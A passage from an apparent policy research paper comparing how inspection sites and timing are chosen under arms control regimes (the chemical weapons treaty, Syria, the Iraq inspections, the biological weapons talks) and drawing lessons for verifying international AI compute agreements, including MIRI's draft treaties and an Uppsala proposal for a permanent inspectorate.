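*Fear of retaliation* explains Sudan less well, since Sudan has little leverage over the United States. It may matter more between strong states. In October 2026, Britain told the council that Russia had repeatedly used Novichok nerve agents (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, *National Statement of the United Kingdom at the OPCW 113th Executive Council*). Yet Britain has never used its right to name a Russian laboratory for inspection. It may have held back because Russia could name Porton Down, Britain's own chemical defence laboratory, the next day, though this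 is a guess. It is easy to imagine the United States and China naming each other's AI laboratories in the same way.

*Deterrence* is harder to judge, because if every state obeyed the treaty for fear of inspectors, nobody would need to request a visit and the record would look just as it does now. Members have destroyed all their declared stockpiles, the last in 2023, according to SIPRI. British guidance for chemical companies from DESNZ, the energy department, describes deterrence as one purpose of verification. But deterrence did not work on Syria, and governments that publicly accuse Russia and Sudan of breaking the treaty evidently do not think it has worked on them either.

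### Syria

Syria joined the treaty in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus had killed hundreds of people. By the following year the OPCW had verified the destruction of the stockpile Syria declared. Reports of chemical attacks continued. Other members could have requested a challenge inspection, but they relied on a series of special bodies:

- From 2014, a Declaration Assessment Team questioned Syria about gaps in its declaration.
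- From the same year, a Fact-Finding Mission examined whether attacks had involved chemical weapons, but not who had carried them out.
- From 2015, a joint mechanism with the United Nations did identify attackers, until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017.
- In 2018, member states voted to give the OPCW an Investigation and Identification Team, which took over that task.

The first two bodies needed Syria's cooperation to work inside the country. Syria refused to deal with the fourth body, which relied on interviews, samples and other evidence gathered elsewhere. In April 2020 the fourth body blamed Syria for two sarin attacks on the town of Ltamenah in 2017, as al-bab's *Syria escalates non-cooperation over chemical weapons* (2021) recounts. A year later the members suspended Syria's voting rights. Russia still calls the fourth body illegitimate, according to a statement by its Permanent Mission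 to the United Nations.

These bodies gave governments a public finding by experts, which was much of what they would have wanted from a challenge inspection, without the risk that inspectors would find an empty building. This may be the simplest reason nobody used the formal procedure in Syria. The July 2025 update lists similar improvised missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Ukraine and the United Kingdom.

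*Protection by allies* also played a part. Russia could not have found the 31 votes needed to stop an inspection of Syria, but as a permanent member of the UN Security Council, it could later veto any penalty if the inspectors found something or Syria locked them out. A state that expects such a veto has less reason to ask for an inspection.

The special bodies did not find the weapons that Syria had hidden, and finding them became possible only after President Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. Syria had declared 26 sites, but the OPCW now has information suggesting that more than 100 others may have been involved, according to the United Nations' *Action Urgently Needed to Clarify, Eliminate Syria's Chemical Weapons*. One visit began with information from the old regime's chemical weapons experts (OPCW, 2026). The new government has handed over more than 100,000 documents, according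 to Homeland Security News Wire's *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

In May 2026 inspectors reported dozens of undeclared munitions in Syria, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). Inspectors could have used a challenge inspection to visit the sites where they were found years earlier, but only if someone had known where to look, and the same would be true of a hidden data centre.

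Another weakness of missions by invitation is that the host can set the terms. After the opposition leader Alexei Navalny was poisoned in 2020, Russia asked for OPCW inspectors. They never went, because Russia set stricter conditions than other countries had, according to TRT World's *Pressure mounts on Syria, Russia to come clean on chemical weapons*. In a challenge inspection, Russia could have argued over the perimeter and covered its equipment, but only within limits set by the treaty.

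It is also uncertain how quickly inspectors could respond to a first request. According to the July 2025 update, 144 of 193 member states had issued or promised the two-year visas that the treaty requires, or had no visa requirement. Fifty-one had not named an airport or other point of entry. A government could use such gaps to delay a team without openly refusing it. The OPCW is also short of money because the United States and other members have paid their dues late. An AI inspectorate would need practice visits from its first year, at least to find out which governments had not arranged visas.

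### The biological weapons protocol

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bans germ weapons but does not provide for inspectors. From 1995 its members negotiated a protocol to add them. Inspecting biological facilities resembles inspecting AI data centres in some ways. The same fermenter can grow a vaccine strain or a weapon, and staff can sterilise it within hours. A drug company's most valuable secret may be the microbe inside, so even a routine sample could reveal it.

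In the biological weapons talks, many European governments wanted the chemical treaty's rule, under which an inspection goes ahead unless members vote to block it. The United States had favoured that kind of rule in the test-ban talks, but now wanted visits to suspected facilities to require a vote of approval. Its position changed because inspectors would be entering the buildings of American companies, which led the world in biotechnology. Their trade association opposed routine visits and wanted a vote to screen out unjustified accusations.

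In early 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise that used both rules. Broadly, investigators would go to the scene of a suspected attack or outbreak unless the council stopped them, but could enter a suspected laboratory or factory only if the council approved. The draft also included random visits to declared facilities, where the host would decide how much visitors saw.

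In July 2001 the United States rejected the whole draft protocol, and the talks collapsed soon afterwards. The US negotiator, Donald Mahley, argued that the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. Supporters replied that the draft was weak partly because negotiators had already made concessions to American industry. Both sides may have been right, because every limit that protected a company's secrets also made it easier to hide a weapon.

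In September 2001 The New York Times reported that American agencies had been running secret biodefence projects, including a small germ factory built from parts that anyone could buy. The government said the work was defensive and legal. Inspectors might have had trouble confirming this, and a rival country would have had a strong reason to name the site for inspection.

The American change of position matters for AI because the United States has many of the largest AI data centres and its companies guard their training methods closely. Its negotiators may well ask again for a green-light rule, under which an inspection goes ahead only if members vote to approve it. China insisted on such a rule in 1996, so the two governments could find it easy to agree on one, and inspectors would then rarely visit either country.

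## What went wrong when states supplied the targets in Iraq?

UN inspectors in Iraq could go anywhere without giving notice or getting a council's approval. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in early 1991, the UN Security Council's ceasefire terms required it to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, along with any ballistic missile with a range over 150 kilometres. The Council gave the nuclear work to the IAEA and created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) for everything else.

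UNSCOM's executive chairman decided where its inspectors went. Rolf Ekéus, a Swedish diplomat, held the post until mid-1997, when Richard Butler, an Australian, succeeded him. According to the United Nations, Iraq had to let UNSCOM's staff travel without advance notice, copy any relevant record and designate "any site whatsoever" for inspection. The commission's 20 other members met only about twice a year to discuss policy and results.

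The chairman could not do much with this authority by himself. UNSCOM spent $25–30 million a year in cash, and governments lent it aircraft, equipment and experts worth about twice as much. Many inspectors were still employed by their own governments while they worked for UNSCOM. It also had no satellites or spies, so it relied on governments to tell it where Iraq might be hiding something.

### How Iraq gained time

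One of the earliest tips was a success. In June 1991 American intelligence tracked suspicious equipment to a military base near Fallujah, and an IAEA team went there. Guards kept the inspectors out while trucks left by another exit. The inspectors photographed the convoy despite warning shots from Iraqi soldiers. The trucks were carrying undeclared calutrons, large magnetic machines for enriching uranium.

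Iraq could often guess where a team was going. Hans Blix, who headed the IAEA in 1991 and later the UN inspections in Iraq, says in Arms Control Today's *Interview with Hans Blix* that Iraqi officials watched which way the inspectors' cars turned when they left their headquarters at the Canal Hotel in Baghdad. The officials could then warn sites in that direction. Some teams first drove around the city to confuse them. Blix thought a few hours' warning was too short to move a missile programme but long enough to hide documents or vials.

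Iraq also delayed inspectors at the gate. In March 1996 it kept teams out of five sites for up to 17 hours. A United Nations list of resolutions shows that the Security Council condemned Iraq's obstruction in June 1996 and three more times in 1997.

In June 1996, Ekéus accepted a compromise under which only four inspectors would normally go in at first if Iraq said a site was sensitive for its national security. The limit gave Iraq something new to argue about, and Blix recalled disputes over whether five or ten inspectors could enter a house that turned out to be empty.

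In February 1998 UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan negotiated a separate procedure for inspecting eight "presidential sites", which required senior diplomats to accompany the inspectors. Charles Duelfer, UNSCOM's American deputy chairman, reported that Iraq had cleared out the sites before the first visits, about a month later, and that those outside Baghdad contained no documents or computers. An AI treaty that made a similar exception for military data centres would have the same weakness, because the operator would know which buildings the exception covered, and arranging for the diplomats would give away the date.

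### Two eavesdropping operations

In 1995 Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of Iraq's weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. He explained that the units hiding the weapons also guarded Saddam, so UNSCOM decided to listen to their radios.

TIME's *Bugging Saddam* (1999) describes how the inspector Scott Ritter, a former US marine, obtained radio scanners from Israeli intelligence. Inspectors carried them around Iraq in backpacks, and UNSCOM timed some inspections in the hope of overhearing orders to move hidden items. A visit could therefore be useful even if the site was empty, because inspectors could listen to how the guards reacted.

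British specialists who went through the recordings found 99% of them useless. In March 1998 American agents entered Iraq as members of an UNSCOM team and installed automatic devices that sent the signals by satellite to the US National Security Agency (NSA). The United States now controlled both the equipment and the recordings.

Ekéus had already complained to the director of the CIA in September 1996 about three joint collection missions that year. The memo he gave the director said that UNSCOM "has been denied access to the data collected by these missions" (quoted in Gellman, 1999, The Washington Post).

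That article appeared on 6 January 1999, the same day as a similar one in The Boston Globe. Advisers to Annan told Gellman that UNSCOM had helped the United States collect intelligence for use against the Iraqi regime. Butler said he had never approved help that served a single country's purposes.

The Clinton administration confirmed that it had intercepted the radio traffic at UNSCOM's request. According to Arms Control Today's *UN Creates New Panel to Review Iraqi Disarmament*, the administration gave Butler and Duelfer the parts relevant to disarmament and kept other material. Officials blamed Iraq for using the same units to protect its weapons and its president. They also conceded to TIME that the recordings could be moderately helpful in identifying bombing targets.

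On 2 March a second article by Gellman (1999) described an operation that was harder to defend. UNSCOM had cameras at more than 300 Iraqi sites, and until March 1996 inspectors drove out to collect the tapes. UNSCOM then began, with Iraq's consent, to send the pictures to Baghdad by radio through a chain of relay stations that American technicians had installed. According to Gellman's sources, the technicians worked for US intelligence and had hidden antennas in the stations to intercept ordinary Iraqi military communications, which had little to do with banned weapons.

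| | Radio scanners | Camera relays |
|---|---|---|
| What they intercepted | Radio traffic of Iraqi security units | Communications between army commanders and their troops |
| Who at UNSCOM knew | Its top leaders | Reportedly only Duelfer |
| Use to UNSCOM | Some, after much sorting | None |
| US government's response | Confirmed the operation | Would not confirm or deny it |

The evidence for the second operation comes from unnamed officials and classified documents that Gellman describes. Ekéus doubted the story because Iraqi technicians often took the relay stations apart and should have noticed extra antennas. But spokesmen for the White House, the Pentagon, the State Department and the CIA declined to repeat earlier denials that the United States had placed secret agents on the teams. Butler said privately that if the story was true, he and Ekéus had been "played for suckers".

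There is less evidence that the United States chose sites to serve its own purposes. Ritter wrote that as many as nine CIA officials worked with UNSCOM around the time of a failed coup in June 1996. An inspection then focused on the Special Republican Guard, and some of the plotters came from units that UNSCOM was trying to inspect. According to IPS, he called this "a strong set of coincidences" but did not claim a clear link. CBS News reported that the administration denied trying to change the regime with intelligence gathered for UNSCOM.

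Even an honest chairman would have struggled to prevent such misuse. UNSCOM had a good reason to inspect the guards' barracks, since the guards hid weapons, but somebody planning a coup or an air strike would also have wanted to know about the barracks. A rival's request to visit a leading AI laboratory would be just as ambiguous, because the laboratory most likely to break a limit on training also has the most valuable secrets.

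The reports in American newspapers made it much harder to send UNSCOM back, because they partly supported Iraq's long-standing claim that the inspectors were spies. But they did not cause the breakdown of inspections, which Iraq had already banned in August 1998. Iraq stopped UNSCOM's monitoring in October, and UNSCOM withdrew its staff in December, just before the United States and Britain bombed Iraq.

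Springer reports in *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime* that Russia called for UNSCOM's abolition. In February 1999 Butler, who already had critics on the Security Council, announced that he would not seek another term. Nobody succeeded him, and the Council replaced UNSCOM in December.

### A new inspectorate

The Council had asked Celso Amorim, a Brazilian diplomat, to chair a panel on how inspections could resume. Amorim (1999), in *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*, sent it several recommendations that bear on the affair:

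- The UN should employ more inspectors directly and borrow fewer from governments.
- It should choose and buy monitoring equipment independently.
- Governments could give the inspectors intelligence, but the relationship should be "one-way only".
- A group of commissioners could oversee the work and consider Iraq's complaints.

Resolution 1284 of December 1999 created the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC) largely along these lines. Its inspectors were international civil servants. A college of commissioners advised the executive chairman, but he still chose the sites. Blix became chairman in 2000.

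The one-way rule would have stopped the United States from using inspectors as informants, but it would not have stopped hidden antennas in a relay station from sending information without an inspector's help. Only control over the equipment and the people who install it would prevent that. An AI inspectorate would be even more exposed to this risk, since it might leave power meters and network taps inside data centres for years. If a government donated those devices, the host would have good reason to take them apart to look for hidden transmitters.

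The rule also has a gap that no contract can close. A government that passes on a tip can use its own satellites and listening posts to watch how the host reacts when the inspectors arrive, so it learns something even if the inspectors tell it nothing more. Visits to other sites at the same time would make the reaction harder to interpret, and the host would find it harder to work out who had informed on it.

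The Washington Institute, an American think tank, argued that Resolution 1284 limited UNMOVIC's independence by giving the Security Council a larger role in managing it. The criticism has some merit, because the Council's members included both Iraq's defenders and the governments that supplied most of the tips. But UNMOVIC's commissioners had no vote on individual visits, so they could not easily leak or delay one.

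Iraq refused to admit UNMOVIC for almost three years and gave way in late 2002, when the United States was threatening to invade. That November, the Council passed Resolution 1441, which abolished the special procedure for presidential sites.

### How good were the tips?

The inspectors returned on 27 November 2002 and left on 18 March 2003. In that time UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites, including 88 that inspectors had never visited before, according to the Arms Control Association's *Inspectors' Accomplishments in Iraq, 2002-2003*. UNMOVIC averaged more than six inspections a day. The IAEA carried out another 237 inspections at 148 sites, 27 of them new.

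UNMOVIC seems to have kept its destinations secret better than its predecessor did. It told the Iraqi escorts which team would leave and when, but not where it was going, and the escorts followed in their own cars. UNMOVIC (2003) reported to the Security Council that all its inspections up to then had been without notice, that access had almost always been prompt, and that it had seen no convincing evidence that Iraq knew of any inspection in advance.

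The tips themselves were poor. Blix said his teams went to many sites on the advice of intelligence agencies and found something at only three. The IAEA lists the finds as a stash of nuclear documents, rocket boosters and several empty warheads for chemical weapons. Blix did not count any of them as weapons of mass destruction.

Just before the war, inspectors checked about three dozen sites that American and British intelligence had named, according to Arab News. If the three finds came from the same group, roughly one tip in twelve led to anything. The low rate is more likely to mean that most of the tips were wrong than that Iraq had emptied the sites in time, because the American teams that searched the country after the invasion concluded in 2004 that it had no stockpiles left.

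The states seem to have believed the intelligence they passed on. Some of it came from defectors and some from satellite photographs. Blix thought intelligence agencies should treat defectors with more caution. In February 2003 US Secretary of State Colin Powell showed the Security Council two satellite images of a munitions depot and said Iraq had cleaned it up before an inspection. Blix replied that the images were taken weeks apart and that the movement at the depot in that time could just as well have been routine. Satellite images of a busy data centre would be at least as ambiguous.

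UNMOVIC's most important result came from Iraq's own declarations rather than from a tip. Iraq had declared test flights in which its al-Samoud 2 missile exceeded the 150-kilometre limit, and inspectors supervised the destruction of 72 of these missiles before they had to leave. Blix also pointed out that UNSCOM had rarely found anything Iraq had concealed. Most of what UNSCOM destroyed had been declared or was at declared sites.

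Inspectors still need intelligence. The nuclear documents were in a scientist's home, which no list of declared sites would have included. A random draw among declared data centres would likewise never pick a hidden one. The tip about the calutrons led to a much bigger discovery than anything UNMOVIC found, so a secretariat that refused all tips would give up its best chance of finding an undeclared site.

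Inspectors also have to persuade governments to share intelligence. Blix said inspectors received little in the early stages and more after Resolution 1441. Amorim's panel expected governments to share more with an organisation that kept secrets well. Governments may share a little less under a one-way rule, since they get nothing back, but they would share far less with an organisation known for leaking.

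The inspectorate therefore needs a way to check a tip before it acts. The panel suggested that the UN and the IAEA should be able to draw their own conclusions from overhead images, and UNMOVIC later used such images and open sources alongside governments' information. An inspectorate for data centres could check tips against electricity bills and chip sales. But checking takes time, and a forbidden training run may last only five weeks. For a declared site, it would be simpler to visit quickly and let the secretariat choose which records to read, because the state that supplied the tip gains little from a visit if it learns nothing from it.

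### What only a defeated country had to accept

Iraq agreed to these inspections on unequal terms. It at first rejected UNSCOM's rights as an infringement of its sovereignty, then signed in May 1991 under heavy pressure, including an implicit threat of renewed war. The monitoring plan required it to accept any inspector UNSCOM chose, so it could not even refuse individual inspectors, a power Iran later used against the IAEA's specialists. Iraq also had to pay for the inspections, partly from oil revenue and frozen assets.

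Even this compulsion worked only some of the time. Iraq obstructed the inspectors for seven years while under economic sanctions, and a chronology from the Washington Institute describes the UN's responses as increasingly weak. By 1999 Russia, France and China wanted the sanctions lifted, but the United States and Britain did not. When inspectors regained full access in 2002, American troops were gathering in the region. The invasion began less than four months later, although the inspectors had asked for more time.

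Nobody could put such pressure on the largest AI powers. The United States and China can each veto a Security Council resolution that would force them to open a data centre. Neither would give a foreign chairman the right to enter "any site whatsoever", and either could leave an agreement if it found a hidden antenna in the inspectors' equipment. But UNMOVIC's rules on staff, equipment and intelligence do not depend on the host having been defeated, and an AI secretariat could adopt them from the start.

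## Which body do AI proposals put in charge?

Two detailed drafts of an AI treaty let a council of states order unannounced inspections. In one draft, 15 states decide by majority. In the other, the council's two members are the United States and China, and each can veto an inspection on its own territory. Other researchers would create a new agency or let an unusual meter reading trigger an inspection automatically, but they leave much of the detail for later.

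Both draft agreements come from people linked to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit. Its leaders, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, argued in a book in September 2025 that AI far more capable than humans would kill everyone if it were built with anything like today's methods. The book's website, If Anyone Builds It, carries a model treaty, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. That November, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) reworked the idea for a coalition led by the United States and China. The table compares these drafts with a proposal for a permanent inspectorate, outlined in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) after an online research event organised by Uppsala University's Alva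 Myrdal Centre.

| Decision | Book treaty | US–China draft | Uppsala inspectorate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A state's request or the agency's own analysis | A state's request or the technical staff's analysis | A computing anomaly, a state's request or a routine plan |
| Site | Council of 15, by majority | United States and China, by consensus | Depends on the trigger |
| Time | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Access within 24 hours of the decision | Not specified |
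| Inspectors | Agency officials whom the accuser and the inspected state both approve | Inspectors whom the accuser and the inspected state both approve | Staff of the new organisation |
| Access | Entry to the site, with few details | Entry to the site, with few details | Left for later work |
| Findings | The council, which reports to all members | The council, by consensus | Not specified |

Neither draft is a negotiating text. The book states that its writers are not policymakers and that many of its numbers are guesses. Scher and colleagues accept that the political will for their agreement does not exist yet.

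Both drafts would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, a tenth of the EU's threshold for extra duties. They would also require owners to keep any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and an undeclared cluster of about that size could fit in an ordinary office. An inspectorate would therefore have far more possible sites to consider than one that looked only for large campuses.

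### A council of fifteen or a council of two

*If Anyone Builds It* reserves five council seats for the permanent members of the UN Security Council: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. The other members of the treaty elect ten more states for two-year terms, with a fair geographical spread. Each council member has one vote, and none has a veto.

The book acknowledges that a government might not trust an international agency to act independently of its most powerful members. As an alternative, it suggests that the United States and China could start with a narrow agreement of their own and bring in other states later.

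Scher and colleagues would put a small council in charge, founded by the two countries that lead in AI. They argue that no agreement can work without those two countries, and that a small council can change the rules faster. The two founders appoint the head of the technical staff and can dismiss him, and each can veto the staff's recommendations. The council could admit more states, but each new member would also gain a veto.

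Both AI drafts model their challenge inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention but reverse its voting rule. The convention lets an inspection go ahead unless three-quarters of the council vote to stop it, while the drafts allow one only if the council approves. Scher and colleagues call challenge inspections a critical function of the agreement but do not explain why they changed the rule.

If Anyone Builds It and Scher and colleagues both allow at most 20 challenge inspections a year on any member's territory. In the book's treaty, the cap gives a state little protection from a hostile majority, because a majority of the council can raise it. In Scher and colleagues' US–China draft, the cap adds no protection for the United States or China, because each can already veto any visit. It protects only the other members, which have no vote on whether inspectors come, and that protection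 lasts until the two powers agree to raise the cap.

The 24-hour deadline is much stricter than the chemical treaty, which lets a state keep inspectors out of an undeclared site for five days. While the inspectors wait, officials from a member state may watch the site and search people and vehicles as they leave. But the 24 hours start only when the council decides, and Scher and colleagues set no deadline for its decision. If a state asks for an explanation first, the suspect gets even more warning, because it has 36 hours to acknowledge the question and five days to answer it.

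Both drafts also require the inspected state to approve the team and do not limit its reasons for refusing, a weakness that has already hurt nuclear inspections in Iran. The technical staff would keep lists of approved inspectors, so nobody would have to argue over names after the 24 hours began. But a state could still keep specialists off the lists, as state A did in the invented case.

### One tip under four voting rules

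Suppose an American agency hears that somebody is running 1,000 undeclared H100s in a warehouse in China. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services can probably find clusters of 10,000 such chips but are unsure about 1,000, so a tip could well be the only way to learn of this one. The chips would be easy enough to get, since the researchers estimate that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. At a realistic speed, 1,000 of them would take about 12 days to reach the limit of 10²⁴ FLOP.

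Suppose the United States accuses China and asks the 15-member council for an inspection. Britain and France support the United States, and Russia supports China. If all 15 members count, the United States needs eight votes, so it has to win over five of the ten elected states. If China accused the United States instead and the same alliances held, China would start with two votes and need six of the ten.

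Now suppose that three elected states vote for the inspection, three vote against it and four abstain because they trade with both countries. That makes six votes in favour, five against and four abstentions. Whether anybody visits the warehouse depends entirely on the rule:

| Rule | Votes needed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Majority of all 15 members | 8 to allow the visit | 6 in favour, so no visit |
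| Majority of those voting | More votes for than against | 6 to 5, so the visit happens |
| Consensus of the United States and China | Both | China refuses, so no visit |
| Blocking vote of three-quarters of the 15 | 12 to stop the visit | At most 5 to stop it, so the visit happens |

The book treaty requires "a majority of the Executive Council" for a challenge inspection, which most naturally means eight of the 15 members. But under another clause, on matters of substance, only members who are present and vote are counted. The accused state's lawyers would surely argue that eight votes are needed. A final text should state the number of votes required.

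The book treaty's articles on the council and on challenge inspections do not bar the suspected state from voting. This matters little if eight of the 15 members must vote for an inspection, because voting against it has the same effect as being absent. It matters more if 12 members must vote against an inspection to block it, because China, if it were the suspect, could cast one of those 12 votes. The chemical treaty avoids the problem by barring both the accuser and the accused from voting.

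Under the consensus rule, China could keep inspectors out however strong the evidence was. It could also protect a friendly country by vetoing a visit there, for instance if a Chinese company rented the same chips in that country. The two powers could easily send inspectors to any country that neither wanted to protect, which is a poor basis for asking other states to join.

With a blocking vote in a council of two, a visit would go ahead unless both members voted to stop it. Either country could then inspect the other whenever it liked, up to 20 times a year. New START worked in much the same way, with 18 visits a year. The cap in the US–China draft would then protect the two countries that negotiate it. But Washington and Beijing would first have to agree, as Washington and Moscow did, on a narrow set of things inspectors may see.

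None of these voting rules would make the visit a complete surprise, because China sits on the council and would hear of the request before the inspectors set out. This may be tolerable for the warehouse. A thousand H100s fill about 125 standard eight-chip servers, and staff could hardly remove them unnoticed in a day while officials searched every lorry.

Watching the gate helps less when the chips are legal and only the training run is forbidden. A declared site with 10,000 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 28 hours. Even if the council approved a visit as soon as the run began, inspectors might not get in until it was nearly over.

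### Inspectors who are already inside

Scher and colleagues therefore want declared sites to be monitored continuously rather than only visited. Monitoring could combine resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, power meters and repeats of declared jobs. If these methods cannot show that the chips are doing permitted work, the owner would have to switch them off. American and Chinese inspectors would also have to be present and give written approval before any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP could start.

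This proposal keeps somebody at every declared site all the time, which nearly removes the question of who chooses the site and time. The book treaty makes it easier for operators to get approval. If its agency does not respond to a planned run within 30 days, the operator may treat the silence as approval, unless the agency has asked for more time.

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), another paper from MIRI's researchers, rates one part of the system, joint monitoring of fences and gates, as highly feasible within two years. Data centres already have fences and security cameras, so the main change would be to give the other side access to the footage. Cameras inside the halls would show whether anybody removed or altered a chip, but not what the chips were computing.

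Resident inspectors are harder to provide. Two Americans and two Chinese at each of 200 sites would require 800 people, and more to cover holidays and night shifts. Scher and colleagues also want the two governments to place auditors in organisations whose work resembles banned research. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to embedded evaluators, but they may be much less willing to accept an auditor from a rival government.

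The draft also allows exceptions for sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, which could have more automatic equipment and fewer foreign inspectors. The technical staff would coordinate these arrangements, subject to a veto by either council member. Scher and colleagues recognise that other states may find the exceptions unfair. A government would also know where to put a forbidden project, the same weakness as in the special procedure for Iraq's presidential sites.

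The draft relies on the United States and China to check for undeclared sites separately, each with its own satellites and spies. Each country promises not to interfere with the other's satellites. The technical staff must give both governments everything they receive or produce, unfiltered, so neither government has to trust the other's account of what a camera recorded.

But the same rule makes it risky to send the technical staff a tip. If an American agency told them about the warehouse, they would have to pass the information to China. The draft protects the names of whistleblowers, but a description of the building might be enough for the Chinese government to identify the whistleblower. A careful agency would keep the tip to itself until it asked for the inspection. The staff would know less than they should about where chips might be hidden and have little chance of checking a weak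 tip before the council met.

If China vetoed the visit, the United States could still use the draft's article on "protective actions". That article lets a state with credible evidence of forbidden AI development impose sanctions, sabotage computers, seize chips or, as a last resort, bomb a data centre. The state does not need the council's permission, but the council reviews the action afterwards, again by consensus.

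It is odd that a state needs its rival's consent to inspect a warehouse but not to destroy it, though the threat of an attack may make the rival hesitate to refuse an inspection. In Iraq, inspectors found nothing to support most of the tips once they had visited the sites. If the rival could veto inspections, the accuser would have to do nothing or act on evidence that nobody had checked on the ground.

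The list of declared sites could also frighten the governments that compile it. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that Iran had agreed to keep its working centrifuges at two sites, both of which Israel and the United States struck in June 2025. The book counts this vulnerability as a benefit of gathering chips in known places, since other states can stop a violator more easily. A defence ministry would more likely see it as a reason to keep some chips off the list.

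### An agency for sites or an agency for regulators

A standing agency could choose declared sites without a vote each time. Belfield proposes an International AI Agency, modelled on the IAEA, that would set safety standards, monitor whether companies follow them and help countries share the benefits of AI. Inspections come in the last of five phases. Their first purpose would be to check that nobody had tampered with monitoring features built into the chips.

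The comparison with the IAEA makes the choice of site look more settled than it is. Belfield writes that participating states "could even allow" the agency's auditors into their data centres, which sounds as if the state would grant access rather than the agency having a right to it. He wants pilot projects first, so that auditors can learn to check a site without revealing its secrets.

To give states a reason to accept the agency, Belfield would stop exports of advanced chips to any country without a regulatory system certified by the agency. The ban would put real pressure on a country that buys all its chips abroad, but little on the United States, because the American company Nvidia designs most of them. Its effect on China would shrink as Chinese factories made more of these chips.

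Belfield's proposed agency would monitor companies and individual data centres. He contrasts it with an International AI Organisation, proposed by Robert Trager and colleagues in 2023, that would certify countries. He compares that organisation to the bodies that oversee aviation and shipping. Under Trager's proposal, national regulators would presumably decide which data centres to inspect, and the organisation would judge whether those regulators did their job.

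This arrangement would be the easiest to fit into existing law. American officials could use warrants, Chinese police could use their own powers, and no foreigner would need a right of entry. But in the invented case, it returns the choice of site to state A's government, which wanted the forbidden run to finish. An organisation that reviews regulators every few years could detect a lazy one, but it would have more trouble detecting a competent one that avoided a single campus for five weeks.

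Trager later wrote a 2025 report on verification for the Oxford Martin School with Ben Harack and others. Scher and colleagues cite it and the work of Baker and colleagues for ways to check what chips are doing. Such technical work affects the choice of site even if it does not cover voting, because it determines who has the evidence. Baker and colleagues list satellite images, social media posts, news reports and suppliers' documents as ways to find hidden clusters. Governments own the best satellites and companies hold the documents, so an agency with neither would depend on what others chose to give it.

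An agency could collect one item on that list itself. IAEA inspectors check the design of nuclear plants, and Baker and colleagues suggest similar checks so that nobody builds a data centre with hidden rooms for undeclared chips. These checks suit routine visits, which require no accusation.

Researchers disagree about how soon inspections could start. Ansari thinks governments could carry out surprise inspections of data centres now, and cites work by Barnett and colleagues that found no technological obstacles to periodic inspections. He also cites Brundage and colleagues, who describe a more demanding audit that combines short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and tests that destroy sample chips. They think this is not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An inspector can walk into a data centre and count servers today, but there is no organisation to send her to a rival's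 data centre.

### What the older treaties chose

The Alva Myrdal Centre keeps a database of arms control agreements from 1959 to 2015. At the research event in April 2026, two teams used it to count which bodies carry out inspections. The database has 99 arrangements for checking compliance, which come from 31 agreements by one team's count and 33 by the other's.

Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues (2026), in *Who Watches?*, found that the parties inspect each other in 58 of 61 arrangements under two-party treaties. In treaties with more members, the parties carry out 53% of the checks, a body that the treaty created 26%, and an existing outside organisation 21%.

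International institutions conduct nine of the 13 challenge inspections in the database, although they run only 21% of all arrangements. About nine of their 21 arrangements are for challenge inspections, compared with about four of the 78 that the parties run themselves.

These figures count treaty provisions and don't measure how well they worked. They include the chemical treaty's challenge inspection, even though no state has ever requested one. They also record who carries out an inspection, not who chooses the site, and in a chemical challenge inspection the accusing state chooses the site. Many of the two-party arrangements come from a few treaties between Washington and Moscow, so the 61 are not all independent decisions.

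The figures show that two rival governments have hardly ever been willing to sign an agreement that hands inspections to a third party. This counts against a powerful international secretariat in a first agreement between the United States and China, and in favour of giving each country its own inspectors, as Scher and colleagues propose.

The two Uppsala teams used the same data but gave different advice. Chennery and colleagues would start with "bilateral government-to-lab oversight" and prepare an international inspectorate for later. The phrase does not make clear whether a government would oversee its own laboratories or the other country's, and the difficulty of the arrangement depends mostly on which is meant. Andersson Sundén and colleagues think bilateral exchanges will not be enough for a global technology and want a new organisation modelled on the chemical inspectorate.

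Much of this disagreement is about timing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues set aside whether the United States and China would agree to a treaty, and ask what inspections a treaty with many members would need. Chennery and colleagues consider which agreement could come first. A two-country agreement now and an inspectorate later would fit both recommendations, though states used to choosing sites themselves may not want to give up that power.

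In the database, all ten clauses that forbid interference with another state's satellites and similar tools come from two-party agreements, as do all seven bans on hiding things from them, so a larger treaty would have no precedent there for either. Both MIRI drafts would extend these promises to every member, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues think would be new and useful. Countries without their own satellites might reasonably ask what they would get in return.

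### Could a meter order the visit?

Andersson Sundén and colleagues want some inspections to start without any state making an accusation. A monitoring network would collect data on electricity, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and readings that companies submit voluntarily. An unexplained anomaly in the data would trigger an inspection. Their reason is that states do not request challenge inspections of a violator with a powerful protector.

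The idea resembles the French and Australian proposal in the test-ban talks, under which evidence from the treaty's own stations would have triggered an inspection unless the council stopped it. The Uppsala team's idea would also avoid the vote over the warehouse. But somebody has to decide how large an anomaly must be to trigger an inspection, and the team leaves this for later work.

A rough calculation shows how much depends on that decision. Imagine 200 declared data centres, each of which sends one reading a week. The reading compares the computing that sensors detect with the computing that the operator declared. Suppose that at honest sites the difference varies around zero with a standard deviation of 5%, because meters are imprecise and jobs do not always run as planned. (The 5% is an assumption.)

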